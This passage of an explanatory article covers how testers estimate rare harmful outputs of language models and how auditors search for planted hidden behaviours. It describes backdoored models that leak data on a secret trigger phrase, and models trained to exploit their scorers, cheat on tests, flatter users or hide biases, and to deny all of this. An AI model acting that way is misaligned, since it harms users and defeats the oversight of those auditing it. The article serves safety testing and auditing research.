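For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and one in 1,000 is above e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 in 100,000. The exponent halves when the prompts are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 is above e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 is above e⁻²·⁵, or 8%. So testers can use 1,000 prompts that would hardly ever cause a failure to forecast that the worst of 100,000 will cause one about 8% of the time.

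The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern that gives a straight line, and it matched their data well in many cases but not all.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly.

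To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so the experiments don't show how accurate the forecasts are when use changes. They also covered an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six. Because the line is based on only ten prompts, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

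### Making the rare answer common

If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to measure this elicitation probability well. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

They create the misbehaving model by adding a list of numbers to the original model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. They draw k answers from this altered model, and a judge decides which are harmful. Each harmful answer then gets a weight:

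weight = (probability that the original model writes this answer) / (probability that the altered model writes it)

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by k. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless but leading questions.

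The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely writes, even if the original sometimes does. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways the judge does not detect.

### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling still has to produce examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that do not need to. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true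 rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which changes the input text to make the chosen token more likely and then corrects for the change. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. Similarly, someone who has never thrown a double six can work out that it should occur one time in 36, if each die shows a six one time in six and the dice are independent. QLD splits the model's internal activity for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. It then counts how many would make the token the top choice.

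All of these methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But many of the estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an auditor would not know.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that allows estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens, probably because its two parts are not really independent.

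Their own method starts with typical examples of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates variations of them, and repeats. If one in ten examples survives each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did best because it erred on the high side, so an auditor worried about a catastrophe might prefer it.

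These experiments are far from a real audit because the models were tiny, the inputs were random tokens, and the failure was a single token that a developer could simply block. Another approach avoids sampling by calculating how randomness in the input passes through the layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this can take much less computation than sampling, but only for untrained networks with random weights.

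### A trigger that no sample contains

Suppose somebody trains a model to leak confidential data whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase of ten random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible phrases, so a random test will almost certainly miss the right one. Ten thousand tests without a leak can still show that ordinary users rarely see one, but an attacker who knows the phrase can cause a leak every time.

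The other methods fail for similar reasons. Good-Turing works from behaviour that has appeared at least once, and the sample may contain nothing like the leak. Jones and colleagues' line rises smoothly from bad prompts to worse ones, but a prompt with nine of the ten tokens may be no more likely to cause a leak than any other prompt. The leak is like the hash-guarded branch, but a tester can't find it simply by reading the network's code.

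Wu and Hilton point out that the probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when the failure is impossible to find. For example, anyone can estimate how likely a cryptographic hash function is to give a particular output by treating its outputs as random. They suggest testing a model on a distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability. An auditor would then have to distinguish a tiny probability of catastrophe from zero, so the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident. No current method is close to doing this for a large language model.

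Testing also faces a theoretical barrier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that nobody can feasibly find by running the classifier on inputs. For two simple types of network, and assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard, it proves that even someone with the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell a backdoored network from a clean one. The paper does not prove this stronger result for transformers, and a less careful attacker may leave traces.

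### What auditors do find

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that aimed to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They had also trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access helped.

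Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on programming tests, in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for 56 models in total. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a simpler or a more thorough method.

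The agent knew that each model had a hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 setups, with 16 audits per model for each. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
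| Model continues a text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Agent writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent underused them. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could make the model continue a text, it never did.

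Tools that examine the inside of the model helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same training, and they slightly lowered the success rate after the more thorough training. In one case, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits with a sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with either of two prompting tools.

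The most successful tools seem to work by getting the model to reveal some of its training data, which the agent was never shown. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias. Having the model continue a text worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%.

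This also explains why the results varied so much with training. Across all setups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and been trained not to confess by the simpler method. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and been trained not to confess by the more thorough method. For these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

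None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours depends on a secret phrase. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, and others appear whenever a certain subject or type of user comes up. AuditBench therefore shows how well auditors find behaviour that a suitable question can reveal, and it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow topic changes a small, recognizable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural behaviour may be spread more widely. But developers can't train a model to deny a behaviour they don't know about, which may make some natural behaviours easier to find.

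From these success rates, we can estimate roughly how much a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If an audit that would find the behaviour 58% of the time finds nothing, the probability that the model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22.2%, the probability falls only to about 8%.
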